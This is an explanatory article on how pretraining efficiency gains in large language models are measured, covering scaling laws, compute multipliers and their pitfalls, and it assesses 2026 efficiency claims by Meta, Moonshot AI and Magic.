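# Pretraining efficiency gains and what they say about progress in frontier AI capability

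## What pretraining is and what an efficiency gain means

Pretraining is the first and broadest phase of training a large language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and code. This phase uses an enormous amount of computation. A pretraining efficiency gain is a reduction in the computation needed to get the same result, and researchers keep finding ways to achieve one. Developers of the most advanced models report severalfold gains, and occasionally gains of tenfold or more, from one generation to the next. If a developer can match last year's pretrained model with a tenth of the computation, how much progress that represents depends on what counts as a match and on what the developer does with the computation it saves.

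### From text to a finished model

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into these pieces. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports that 96 gigabytes of web text contained 16.2 billion words and became 22.9 billion tokens, so a token averaged about 4.2 bytes, or 0.7 words. During pretraining, the model is given a sequence of tokens and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Large runs repeat this over trillions of tokens.

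Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but does not yet follow instructions or behave like an assistant, as Meta's Llama Team (2024) explains in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. All later training is called post-training. For Llama 3, this meant fine-tuning on example answers and on human preferences between answers, and Meta also taught the model to use tools at this stage. OpenAI makes the same distinction in a 2026 essay on its own pretraining, and holds that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities and the later steps draw them out. On that view, a gain in pretraining affects what a model is fundamentally able to do, though a reader who credits more to post-training will consider the same gain less important.

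A developer who already has a strong model can also train another one on its outputs, which is called distillation. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller copy of the language model BERT. According to a newsletter post from the research organisation Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That is an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reach a level of capability that somebody has already reached, but it does little to help a developer reach a new level first.

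### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Developers measure pretraining by the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

If a model predicts four tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, its losses in base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2 bits per token. In natural logarithms, which research papers usually use, the same average loss is 1.39 nats. Perplexity reverses the logarithm, giving 2² = 4 from bits or e^1.39 ≈ 4 from nats. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss, and OpenAI's value of about 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on an OpenAI dataset, corresponds to a perplexity of about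 2.5. A compression program could use the model's probabilities to store the four tokens in 8 bits, and in this sense OpenAI describes pretraining as training a compressor.

Loss per token can't be used to compare models with different tokenizers, because a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves the model with fewer but harder predictions. The usual alternative is bits per byte, which *Byte Language Models* (2026) calculates by dividing the loss per token in nats by ln 2 and multiplying by the number of tokens per byte of text. At 4.2 bytes per token, the example's 2 bits per token equal 0.48 bits per byte. At 5 bytes per token, predictions of the same quality would have a higher loss per token, about 2.4 bits, but the same bits per byte.

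*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte depends somewhat on the tokenizer, although many papers call it independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo computed bits per byte on English web text for untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary equal probability. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token. The two effects do not cancel, and the score was best at a vocabulary of around 24,000. Two published tokenizers, both with vocabularies of 200,000, differed by 0.88 bits per byte. Trained models' predictions are far from uniform, so the tokenizer is unlikely to skew a real comparison by nearly that much. Still, a developer who changes tokenizer between model generations cannot attribute the whole change in bits per byte to better learning.

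The choice of test text matters as much as the unit. A model can memorise passages from its training data, so developers keep some text out of training and measure the loss on this held-out data. Kaplan and colleagues held out 660 million tokens. The validation set for OLMo 3, an openly documented model, contains 18,523 documents from web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit, code and Wikipedia. Keeping such text out of training is hard because copies of it appear elsewhere on the web. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that their model Chinchilla reached a perplexity of 7.16 on WikiText-103, against 7.75 for its predecessor Gopher. They warned that Chinchilla had trained on four times as much data, so leaked test text may have improved its score.

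### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) in a training run. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, a simple approximation serves:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Kaplan and colleagues explain where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. This forward pass takes about 2N operations and is enough to make a prediction. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how a change in each parameter would change the loss and takes about 4N operations. The total is about 6N per token. The approximation ignores the operations that relate each token to the others in its context, which are a small share of the total unless the context is long compared with the width of the network.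 In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token, N is the number of active parameters.

The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of these numbers is 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Llama Team reports 3.8 × 10²⁵. Counts from different papers can differ more. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher, while Hoffmann and colleagues give 5.76 × 10²³. A 5% difference hardly matters when the gains in dispute are factors of three or ten. The formula's more serious limitation is that it covers one pretraining run and none of the experiments, failed attempts or post-training around it.

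### Scaling laws and the compute-optimal model

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss fell along smooth power laws as parameters, data or compute grew. Such a fitted curve is called a scaling law. When compute was used efficiently, the loss was proportional to C^−0.050, where C is compute, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. With ample data, doubling the parameters lowered it by 5%.

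Each curve belongs to one training recipe, a particular combination of architecture, optimiser, data and settings. A better recipe has a lower curve. The efficiency gain is the horizontal distance between the two curves, or how many times more compute the old recipe needs to reach the same loss as the new one (the compute multiplier). On Kaplan's curve, reaching the same loss with a tenth of the compute is therefore the same improvement as reaching an 11% lower loss with the same compute.

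A scaling law also helps a developer divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more data. The best split, called compute-optimal, avoids both a model too large to be trained enough and one too small to make use of all the data. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute (C) to enlarge the model, with parameters (N) growing as C^0.73 and training tokens (D) only as C^0.27. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

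Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, overturned this advice in 2022. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split by three methods. One of them fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite training data. If 6ND is fixed at the compute budget C, the N that minimises L is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the best N and D both grow as the square root of compute, so a budget 100 times larger is best spent on ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. All three methods gave results close to this, with exponents for N of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

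Part of the disagreement with Kaplan came from the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, which normally falls during a training run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all run lengths and measured losses partway through, before the rate had come down. This made short runs look worse than they were and distorted the estimate of how fast data should grow with the compute budget. Many of their models were also very small.

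The DeepMind group tested its conclusion by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but on 1.4 trillion tokens and with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0%. The group acknowledges that this was a single pair of large runs, and the best ratio is not always 20. The replication attempt *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites later work in which better data favoured fewer tokens per parameter, whereas Meta's scaling laws supported about 39 for the largest Llama 3 model.

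Such curves can predict loss accurately a short way beyond their data and still leave its floor uncertain. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, fitted one to models of 60 to 271 million parameters and predicted the losses of a 778-million-parameter model to within 0.3%. But the same fit put the floor, E, at 0.5, the lowest value they had allowed, so the data did not determine it. This uncertainty makes it hard to extrapolate an efficiency gain to much larger models.

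### Why developers overtrain

Compute-optimal training minimises training compute and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Running a model takes roughly 2N operations per token, because it needs only the forward pass. Running it has therefore used as much compute as training it once it has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, which for the largest Llama 3 is about 47 trillion tokens. A developer who expects heavy use does better to train a smaller model on far more data than is compute-optimal. This is called overtraining, and it uses extra training compute to save compute on every token the model later processes. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds that the case for overtraining is stronger when a system makes repeated attempts at each problem, since a small model can make more attempts for the same money.

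That paper's examples include Meta's Llama 2 7B, with a value of about 290, and Google's Gemma 2 9B, with a value of about 889. These values are tokens per parameter, although the paper labels them multiples of the recommended ratio. The actual multiples are about 14 and 44.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute by 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
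| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 889 | 4.3 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Gemma 2 9B took nearly as much compute to train as Gopher, with about a thirtieth of the parameters. High ratios of training tokens to parameters are now common. Huang and colleagues collected 257 base models whose developers state both counts, and found a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter for conventional models of 1 to 10 billion parameters and 210 for those of 10 to 100 billion. Mixture-of-experts models had a median of 1,640 per active parameter. The sample excludes models whose developers keep these counts secret, so it may not represent the most advanced commercial models. Where overtraining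 is common, old models are poor baselines for measuring efficiency gains. An overtrained model has used more compute than its loss required, so a new recipe in a compute-optimal run will look more efficient beside it than it really is.

### What a gain can buy

With a tenfold efficiency gain, the developer in the opening question could train last year's model again using a tenth of the compute. That would free computers for other work and let poorer competitors train the model too, but the best available model would be no better than before. The developer could instead use its full compute budget to train a better model, which the old recipe could have matched only with more compute, though not necessarily ten times as much. In his blog post *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, the researcher Anson Ho points out that people often conflate the compute that new methods save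 in matching old results with the extra compute that old methods need to match new ones. The two factors are equal if the recipes' curves are parallel, meaning that the old recipe needs the same multiple of the new one's compute at every scale. Ho found little reliable experimental evidence on how far they differ.

A developer can also use an efficiency gain to make a model that needs less compute to run. Chinchilla did this while also improving performance. It outperformed Gopher with the same training compute and a quarter of the parameters. The two aims can conflict, as they do in experiments by Huang and colleagues. Their technique, latent feedback, passes the model's final internal state for each token into the input for the next. It raises training compute per token by 20 to 27% and leaves the compute needed to generate each token unchanged. When model size was fixed and data was plentiful,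 it reached the loss of an ordinary Transformer with up to 48% less training compute; with scarce data it could need 8% more. By their fitted law, however, a developer free to choose the model's size would get a slightly lower loss, by 0.006 to 0.012, from spending the same compute on a larger ordinary Transformer. The 48% saving therefore helps a developer who has to serve a small model cheaply, but not one who wants the lowest loss from a given amount of training compute.

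## How a compute multiplier is calculated

A developer can rarely afford to train its largest model with both the old and new recipes, so it trains small models with each, fits a scaling curve to each set of results, and measures how far apart the curves are. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to make the comparison fair and to know how far beyond the data the curves hold.

### From two curves to one number

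For each recipe, the researcher trains a series of models on the same text over a range of compute budgets. Small models, trained on proportionally less data, keep this cheap. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate that one run with a billion parameters costs as much as 64 runs with 134 million, or 1,024 runs with 34 million. The researcher then fits a curve to the final losses of each series:

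L(C) = E + A × C^(−a)

Hoffmann's formula takes this form when the developer chooses the best model size for each budget. E is the same floor as before, A sets the height of the curve above it, and the exponent a sets how steeply the curve falls. L − E is the reducible loss, the only part of the loss that more compute or a better recipe can lower.

Turning the formula round gives the compute that a recipe needs for a chosen loss:

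C(L) = (A / (L − E))^(1/a)

The multiplier is the ratio of the two recipes' requirements:

multiplier(L) = C_old(L) / C_new(L)

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) calls the same quantity compute-equivalent gain. Meta and the AI company Magic have used the method to describe their new models.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute multiplier, which is measured against a fixed reference recipe. If a recipe is ten times as efficient as the reference, a 10²⁴ FLOP training run has an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount the reference recipe would need to reach the same loss.

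As a hypothetical example, suppose the old recipe has a floor of 1.7, a reducible loss of 1.0 at 10²¹ FLOP, and an exponent of 0.15. A thousand times more compute multiplies the reducible loss by 1000^(−0.15), or 0.355, so the loss at 10²⁴ FLOP is 2.055. The table compares this recipe with two improved ones. The first has a multiplier of 10 at every scale. The second has the same loss as the old recipe at 10²¹ FLOP but an exponent of 0.17.

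| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, old recipe | Loss, constant 10× recipe | Loss, steeper recipe | Multiplier of the steeper recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 4.518 | 3.695 | 4.936 | 0.4 |
| 10²¹ | 2.700 | 2.408 | 2.700 | 1.0 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.055 | 1.951 | 2.009 | 2.5 |
| 10²⁷ | 1.826 | 1.789 | 1.795 | 6.3 |

At 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenfold gain in efficiency lowers the loss only from 2.055 to 1.951, or about 5%.

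### Constant and scale-dependent gains

The tenfold recipe in the table has the same floor and exponent as the old recipe, but its A is 29% smaller. On a log-log plot of reducible loss, the two recipes' curves are parallel, so a researcher could measure the gain on tiny models and apply it to huge ones.

The steeper recipe has no single multiplier. If C is the compute that the new recipe uses, the multiplier is

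(C / 10²¹)^(0.17/0.15 − 1) = (C / 10²¹)^0.133

so each tenfold increase in compute raises it by 36%. This is a scale-dependent gain. It would pass the constant tenfold recipe only at about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. In a test at 10¹⁸ FLOP, on the other hand, the old recipe would need only 40% as much compute as the new one, and a developer who tested no further would reject a recipe that wins at scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility, and they attribute most of the historical gain in efficiency to two scale-dependent changes.

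For such a recipe, the multiplier depends on Ho's distinction between matching old results and matching new ones. Suppose the last model used the old recipe with 10²¹ FLOP and its successor uses the steeper one with 10²⁴. The new recipe saves no compute when reproducing the last model, but the old recipe would need 2.5 times the compute to reproduce the successor. Ho's post, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, also describes an analysis of image classifiers in which the estimated speed of progress varied about tenfold with the level of performance the analysts chose to match. The multiplier also depends slightly on which recipe's compute is used to index it. Gundlach and colleagues use the old recipe's compute, which makes the steeper recipe's multiplier at 10²⁴ FLOP 2.3 instead of 2.5.

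Effective compute has these same ambiguities and also depends on the choice of reference recipe. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in training compute, which grows over time. The multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, the recurrent networks that Transformers replaced, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. The recipe doesn't change during the series, so the 63% growth comes entirely from LSTMs falling further behind as compute increases. Any reported growth in effective compute should therefore come with the reference recipe and the scale of the comparison.

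A developer who has improved several parts of a recipe also has to measure the improvements together. Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of improvements over an LSTM and measured a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separately measured gains gives 21.7-fold.

### How small errors in loss become large errors in compute

Scaling curves are shallow, so a small vertical error becomes a large horizontal one. On the old recipe's curve, an error of 0.01 in a loss of 2.055 shifts the estimate of compute by about 21%. Near any point on the curve, the proportional error in compute is approximately

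(error in loss) / (a × (L − E))

The denominator shrinks as the loss approaches the floor, so the same error of 0.01 corresponds to 7% of compute at 10²¹ FLOP and 74% at 10²⁷. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that, on a curve with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, a 2% change in loss corresponds to roughly a 40% change in compute. In the invented example, a 2% change in loss at 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to more than a factor of two in compute.

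These figures assume that the researcher knows the curve. In practice, small models often leave the floor uncertain, as they did in the fit by Huang and colleagues. Suppose the old recipe's true floor is 1.7, but a researcher with runs between 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP fits a floor of 1.8. A slightly larger exponent, 0.162, compensates for the error over that range, keeping the fitted curve within 0.01 of the true one. At 10²⁴ FLOP, however, the fitted curve gives a loss of 2.095, which the real recipe reaches with half the compute. At 10²⁷ FLOP the discrepancy is a factor of 19, so a researcher who fitted the correct floor to one recipe and the wrong floor to an identical one would calculate a 19-fold efficiency gain where there was none.

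Lourie and colleagues found this instability in real fits. They estimated scaling laws repeatedly from separate samples of 128 runs, with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data, but their floors varied widely. The researchers then compared two versions of the Transformer that differ in whether a normalisation step, which rescales the signals inside the network, comes before or after each main operation. When they fitted a separate floor for each version, "after" appeared to overtake "before" at scales beyond any they had tested, but with one shared floor "before" stayed ahead. They preferred "before", partly because it did better at the scales they tested and partly because "after" was harder to tune.

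Assuming a shared floor is reasonable when both recipes train on the same text with the same tokenizer, since the unpredictability of the text does not depend on the network. The assumption is doubtful when the new recipe includes new training data, so Lourie and colleagues limit their method to changes in the model. Researchers can calculate the safest multiplier without a floor, by choosing a loss that both recipes have reached and interpolating between neighbouring runs.

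### An example: growing a model during training

In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the disputed question of whether a change of architecture can make a scaling curve steeper. Researchers have generally expected such changes only to lower the curve. Chen and colleagues tested several changes that affect a network's depth, meaning the number of layers each token passes through.

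Their most successful variant starts training with a shallower network. Partway through, it copies several trained middle layers and stacks the copies to make the network deeper for the rest of training. A looped version passes each token through the same middle layers more times without adding parameters. The simplest variant keeps the depth unchanged and adds what the researchers call a boundary operator, which normalises the running signal at a few points in the network and adds back the output of the early layers.

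The group fitted a separate compute-optimal recipe to each architecture. It tuned the settings of a small base model on a billion tokens, then found the best number of tokens per parameter at five compute budgets. For the growing models, it also searched for the best moment to grow. Finally, it fitted a rule for lowering the learning rate as models get larger. The ordinary Transformer did best with about 5 tokens per parameter, the boundary-operator variant with 6, and the growing models with 7 or 8, calculated from their starting size. After this tuning, the group trained each full series, from about 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP.

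The boundary operator's multiplier over the ordinary Transformer was 1.12 at the bottom of this range and 1.25 at the top. The multiplier rose from 1.30 to 1.55 for the growing model with copied layers and reached 1.36 for its looped counterpart. These numbers come from interpolation between trained models, so they do not depend on an extrapolated floor. As a control, the group trained an ordinary Transformer with more layers for its width. Its multiplier stayed at about 1.08 across the range, so extra depth by itself gave only a constant gain.

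The exponents did change slightly. On FineWeb, a public collection of web text, the exponent was 0.1113 for the ordinary Transformer and 0.1168 for the growing one. The gap was almost the same on a second collection, FineWeb-Edu, where the exponents were 0.1095 and 0.1146. A 5% difference in the exponent raises the multiplier by 11 or 12% for every tenfold increase in compute. The reported standard errors of the exponents are below 0.001, so scatter around the fitted lines is unlikely to explain the gap. But those errors were calculated as if the floor were known, and the group fitted the floor to the ordinary Transformer alone.

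The group tested the law outside its data by training a growing model that ended with 7.4 billion parameters. The run used 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, eight times the largest budget in the fit, and its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. The fitted curves give a multiplier of 1.8 at this budget and 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP, a budget typical of modern pretraining. The large run supports the growing model's curve, but the ordinary Transformers were trained with only up to about 10²⁰ FLOP, so the 1.8 still depends on extrapolating the baseline curve. The 2.7 requires extrapolating both curves across almost four more powers of ten.

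The same 7.4-billion-parameter model matched an estimated score for the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on CORE, a set of 22 language tasks, with roughly a twentieth of the compute. Chen and colleagues call this comparison indicative because the two models learned from different data and the GPT-3 score came from a separate evaluation. On the same tasks, they project a compute advantage of 2.5 to 3.5 times over their own Transformer. Only this second comparison measures the effect of the new architecture, so most of the twentyfold saving comes from other differences between a 2020 model and a 2026 one.

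### Untuned baselines

The most common way to get a large multiplier by accident is to compare a carefully tuned new recipe with a poorly tuned old one. Every recipe has hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training, and a poor choice raises the loss just as a poor architecture would. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. The standard optimiser is AdamW, and the inventors of many alternatives had claimed that theirs trained models up to twice as fast.

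Several of the earlier comparisons ran AdamW with a learning rate from GPT-3's recipe. On a model of about 100 million parameters, Wen and colleagues changed that one setting and made AdamW up to twice as fast. They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers with equal care. To calculate each speedup, they fitted AdamW's loss against the number of training tokens at a fixed model size, and found how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss. None of the ten was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

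Giving both recipes identical settings does not make the comparison fair, because the best settings can differ between them. The optimiser Lion worked best with a weight decay (a setting that continually shrinks the parameters) of about 0.6, while AdamW worked best with about 0.1. Comparing half-finished runs to save money is also unreliable, since Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross, sometimes more than once, as the learning rate fell towards the end of training. Another optimiser, Sophia, was originally compared with an AdamW baseline that had a properly tuned learning rate, but the software had not fully shuffled the training data, which changed the best learning rate. With thorough shuffling, Sophia offered no significant speedup on models below half a billion parameters.

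Poor tuning can also distort the exponent in either direction. When Chen and colleagues trained their boundary-operator model with the ordinary Transformer's settings, its loss at the base size rose by only 0.008, but its advantage no longer grew with scale, so a researcher who skipped the separate tuning would have reported a constant gain. When they left every architecture's learning rate unchanged as models grew, the ordinary Transformer's performance suffered most, which made the new designs look better than they were.

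Smaller models need more tuning, so their best loss is easier to misjudge. Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations of settings and found that 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, against 28.1% at 134 million. With 4 combinations per model size they could see no scaling law, and they obtained an accurate one only with 256. If bad settings raise the losses of the smallest models most, the fitted curve is too steep and predicts too low a loss at large scale.

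### Gains that fade

Even a gain over a well-tuned baseline may shrink as models get larger. Wen and colleagues found that the best new optimisers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models of 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Their scaling laws predicted that one of them, Muon, would have a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. A developer who applied the 1.4 measured on the small model to a frontier run would therefore have overestimated the run's effective compute.

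Other groups that measured the same optimiser, Muon, got different results. Qiu and colleagues cite one study that found a steady twofold gain between 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Their own experiments found a gain of about 1.4-fold from 190 million to 1.4 billion, with no decline. They attribute the conflict mainly to how each group chose settings for its larger models, which are too expensive to tune directly. The gain held steady when they scaled the learning rate and weight decay by rules derived for each optimiser, but quickly vanished when they scaled them wrongly. Wen and colleagues had predicted the settings for their 1.2-billion-parameter models from smaller ones and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW, so any error in Muon's predicted settings would have lowered its measured gain.

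Tuning may not be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the study by Qiu and colleagues, found that Muon's gain stayed constant when they made models only wider but shrank when they made them both wider and deeper, as developers normally do. For models of around a billion parameters, careful researchers' estimates of the multiplier from this single, widely studied change range from 1.1 to 2. Claims about whole recipes at a thousand times the compute deserve at least as wide a margin of error.

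### Operations and hours

A compute multiplier measures savings in arithmetic operations, but a developer pays for chip time. That time also depends on hardware utilisation, the share of the chips' maximum arithmetic speed that a run achieves. Suppose a new recipe has a multiplier of 1.5, but its operations suit the hardware less well and utilisation falls from 45% to 30%. The new run performs two-thirds of the operations at two-thirds of the speed, so it takes as long as the old run and costs the same.

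Optimisers show the same problem on a smaller scale. Muon and its relatives process whole matrices of parameters at each step, which takes extra work. Wen and colleagues counted tokens, which leaves this work out, but they put it at under 10% in a good implementation. An overhead of that size is small relative to a gain of 1.4, but it could cancel most of a gain of 1.1. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared wall-clock times and found that SOAP, another optimiser of this type, slowed down the most as models grew.

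A real improvement may also not show up in the count of operations. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of Flash Attention, a way of organising the calculations that relate tokens to one another. It shortens training without reducing the number of operations, so its compute multiplier is 1 however much time it saves. Drawing the same curves with training time in place of FLOP captures such savings. Chen and colleagues did this for their growing models on Nvidia H100 chips, and the advantage still increased with scale. A result measured in training time applies only to one kind of chip and one implementation, whereas a count of operations applies to any machine, so a developer deciding whether to adopt a recipe needs both.

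## What developers have claimed for new model generations

In 2026, Meta reported a pretraining efficiency gain of more than tenfold, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported about 2.5-fold, and Magic, a small company building coding agents, reported about fiftyfold. Each company measured its own recipe and chose the older model to compare it with, so the figures cannot be used to rank the companies. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) uses the open model Kimi K2 as a common baseline and puts Meta's gain at 3.3-fold and Moonshot's at 2.5-fold. This reduces Meta's lead over Moonshot from a factor of four to about a third.

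### One recipe and several baselines

Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, after nine months of changes to its model architecture, optimisation and data curation. *Introducing Muse Spark* (Meta, 2026) reports that the company measured the effect of these changes by fitting a scaling law to a series of small models. It says the new recipe needed "over an order of magnitude less compute" to match Llama 4 Maverick, released a year earlier. Meta does not name the test data, state either model's compute, or say whether it compared loss on held-out text or scores on tasks. The figure describes the recipe, and Muse Spark itself may have used more or less compute than Maverick. Readers cannot tell which, because Meta has kept the model's size, architecture and training data secret, as *Life After Llama* reports.

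Muse Spark was codenamed Avocado before its release. The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year* relays a report by The Information about a memo from that time. In the memo, product manager Megan Fu called Avocado ten times as efficient as Maverick and a hundred times as efficient as Behemoth, a larger model from the same Llama 4 family. The same recipe therefore has a gain of 100, 10 or 3.3, depending on whether the baseline is Behemoth, Maverick or Kimi K2. The report does not explain why Behemoth was so much less efficient than Maverick. Perhaps the gain grows with scale, so that matching a larger model saves proportionally more. Behemoth's training may also have gone badly, in which case much of the hundredfold gain reflects Meta's earlier mistakes.

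Llama 4 was an easy baseline for Meta to beat. Kahn recalls in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026) that critics widely dismissed it as a dud, so some of the tenfold gain over Maverick probably came from catching up with methods that competitors already used. The 3.3-fold gain over Kimi K2, a well-regarded model that was nine months old when Muse Spark appeared, is a better guide to how far Meta moved beyond what others could do.

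Outsiders have tested the finished Muse Spark, but not Meta's claim of a tenfold gain in pretraining efficiency. The model ranked fourth on the Intelligence Index, which the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. In Meta's own tests, Kahn reports, it scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, against 92.7% to 94.3% for the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it beat all of them on the medical benchmark HealthBench Hard. Llama 4 was far below this level, but the gap does not confirm the tenfold gain. Muse Spark reasons step by step before it answers, which Meta's earlier models did not do, so its scores also reflect reasoning training and extra computation at the time of use. Llama 4's published scores are also a poor baseline, because Meta later admitted that it had obtained some of them with specialised versions it never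 released. To test the claim directly, outsiders would need Muse Spark's base model, and Meta has not published the weights.

### Moonshot's smaller figure

In July 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced an improvement of about 2.5-fold in "overall scaling efficiency" over Kimi K2, released a year earlier. The gain combines the effects of several changes. K3 relates tokens to one another in a new way, called Kimi Delta Attention. Its layers can draw selectively on the output of earlier layers, and it uses only 16 of its 896 experts (the interchangeable subnetworks of a mixture-of-experts model) for each token. Moonshot also refined its data and training methods. The company gives no separate figure for any of these changes, and neither the announcement nor the abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), defines scaling efficiency or names the text used to measure it.

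The 2.5-fold gain is smaller than Meta's, but it is measured against Kimi K2, which was already efficient. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes training with a modified version of Muon, an optimiser that researchers have estimated to be 1.1 to 2 times as efficient as AdamW. The 2.5-fold figure therefore excludes the gain from adopting Muon, which a developer switching from AdamW in the same year could have counted as new.

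K3 is also much larger than K2, with 104 billion active parameters instead of 32 billion. If Moonshot trained it on at least as many tokens, it used at least 3.25 times the compute. Multiplying that by the 2.5-fold efficiency gain gives at least eight times the effective compute, and more of the increase would come from scale than from the better recipe. K3 was close to the frontier at release, scoring 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, third overall, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount alternative, so it used the efficiency gain to improve the model rather than to lower the price.

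Outside researchers have tested one of K3's components, Kimi Delta Attention, at small scale. *Complex KDA* (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with this component and to ordinary Transformers, with up to 1.7 billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens. The advantage over the Transformer shrank when small models were heavily overtrained, although the fitted exponents did not clearly show the decline. If the same happens at large scale, a multiplier measured in compute-optimal runs would overstate an architecture's value to developers who overtrain, as most now do.

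### What Magic measured

Magic supports its claim with much more evidence than Meta or Moonshot. In September 2026 it published losses for four models trained with its current recipe, on compute budgets ranging from the order of 10²¹ to 1.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It also measured the losses of four open base models on the same text: DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Magic then fitted a curve to its own models' losses and used it to estimate how much compute its recipe needs to match each competitor. This method needs only one loss per competitor, so Magic did not have to guess how the competitors' recipes scale. The competitors' losses all fall between those of Magic's smallest and largest models, so the multipliers do not depend on extrapolating Magic's curve.

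The headline figure comes from a comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which used 9.67 × 10²⁴ FLOP and reached 0.202 bits per byte on private code. A Magic model reached the same score with 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP, half of GPT-3's training compute. Dividing DeepSeek's compute by Magic's gives a ratio of 61, while Magic's fitted curve gives 48. Rounding and scatter around the curve could easily account for the difference. A change of 0.001 bits per byte corresponds to about 14% of compute between Magic's second and third models, and about 34% between the third and fourth.

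To keep its test text out of its own training data, Magic discarded any test document that shared 96 consecutive characters with that data or resembled it too closely. It could not do the same for the competitors' training data, but any leak there would make the competitors look better and Magic's multiplier smaller. Models can also learn the quirks of the software that extracts text from documents, so Magic used different software for the test text than for the training data. If Magic trained on a lot of code similar to the test code, its model would still have an advantage that no search for copies could detect.

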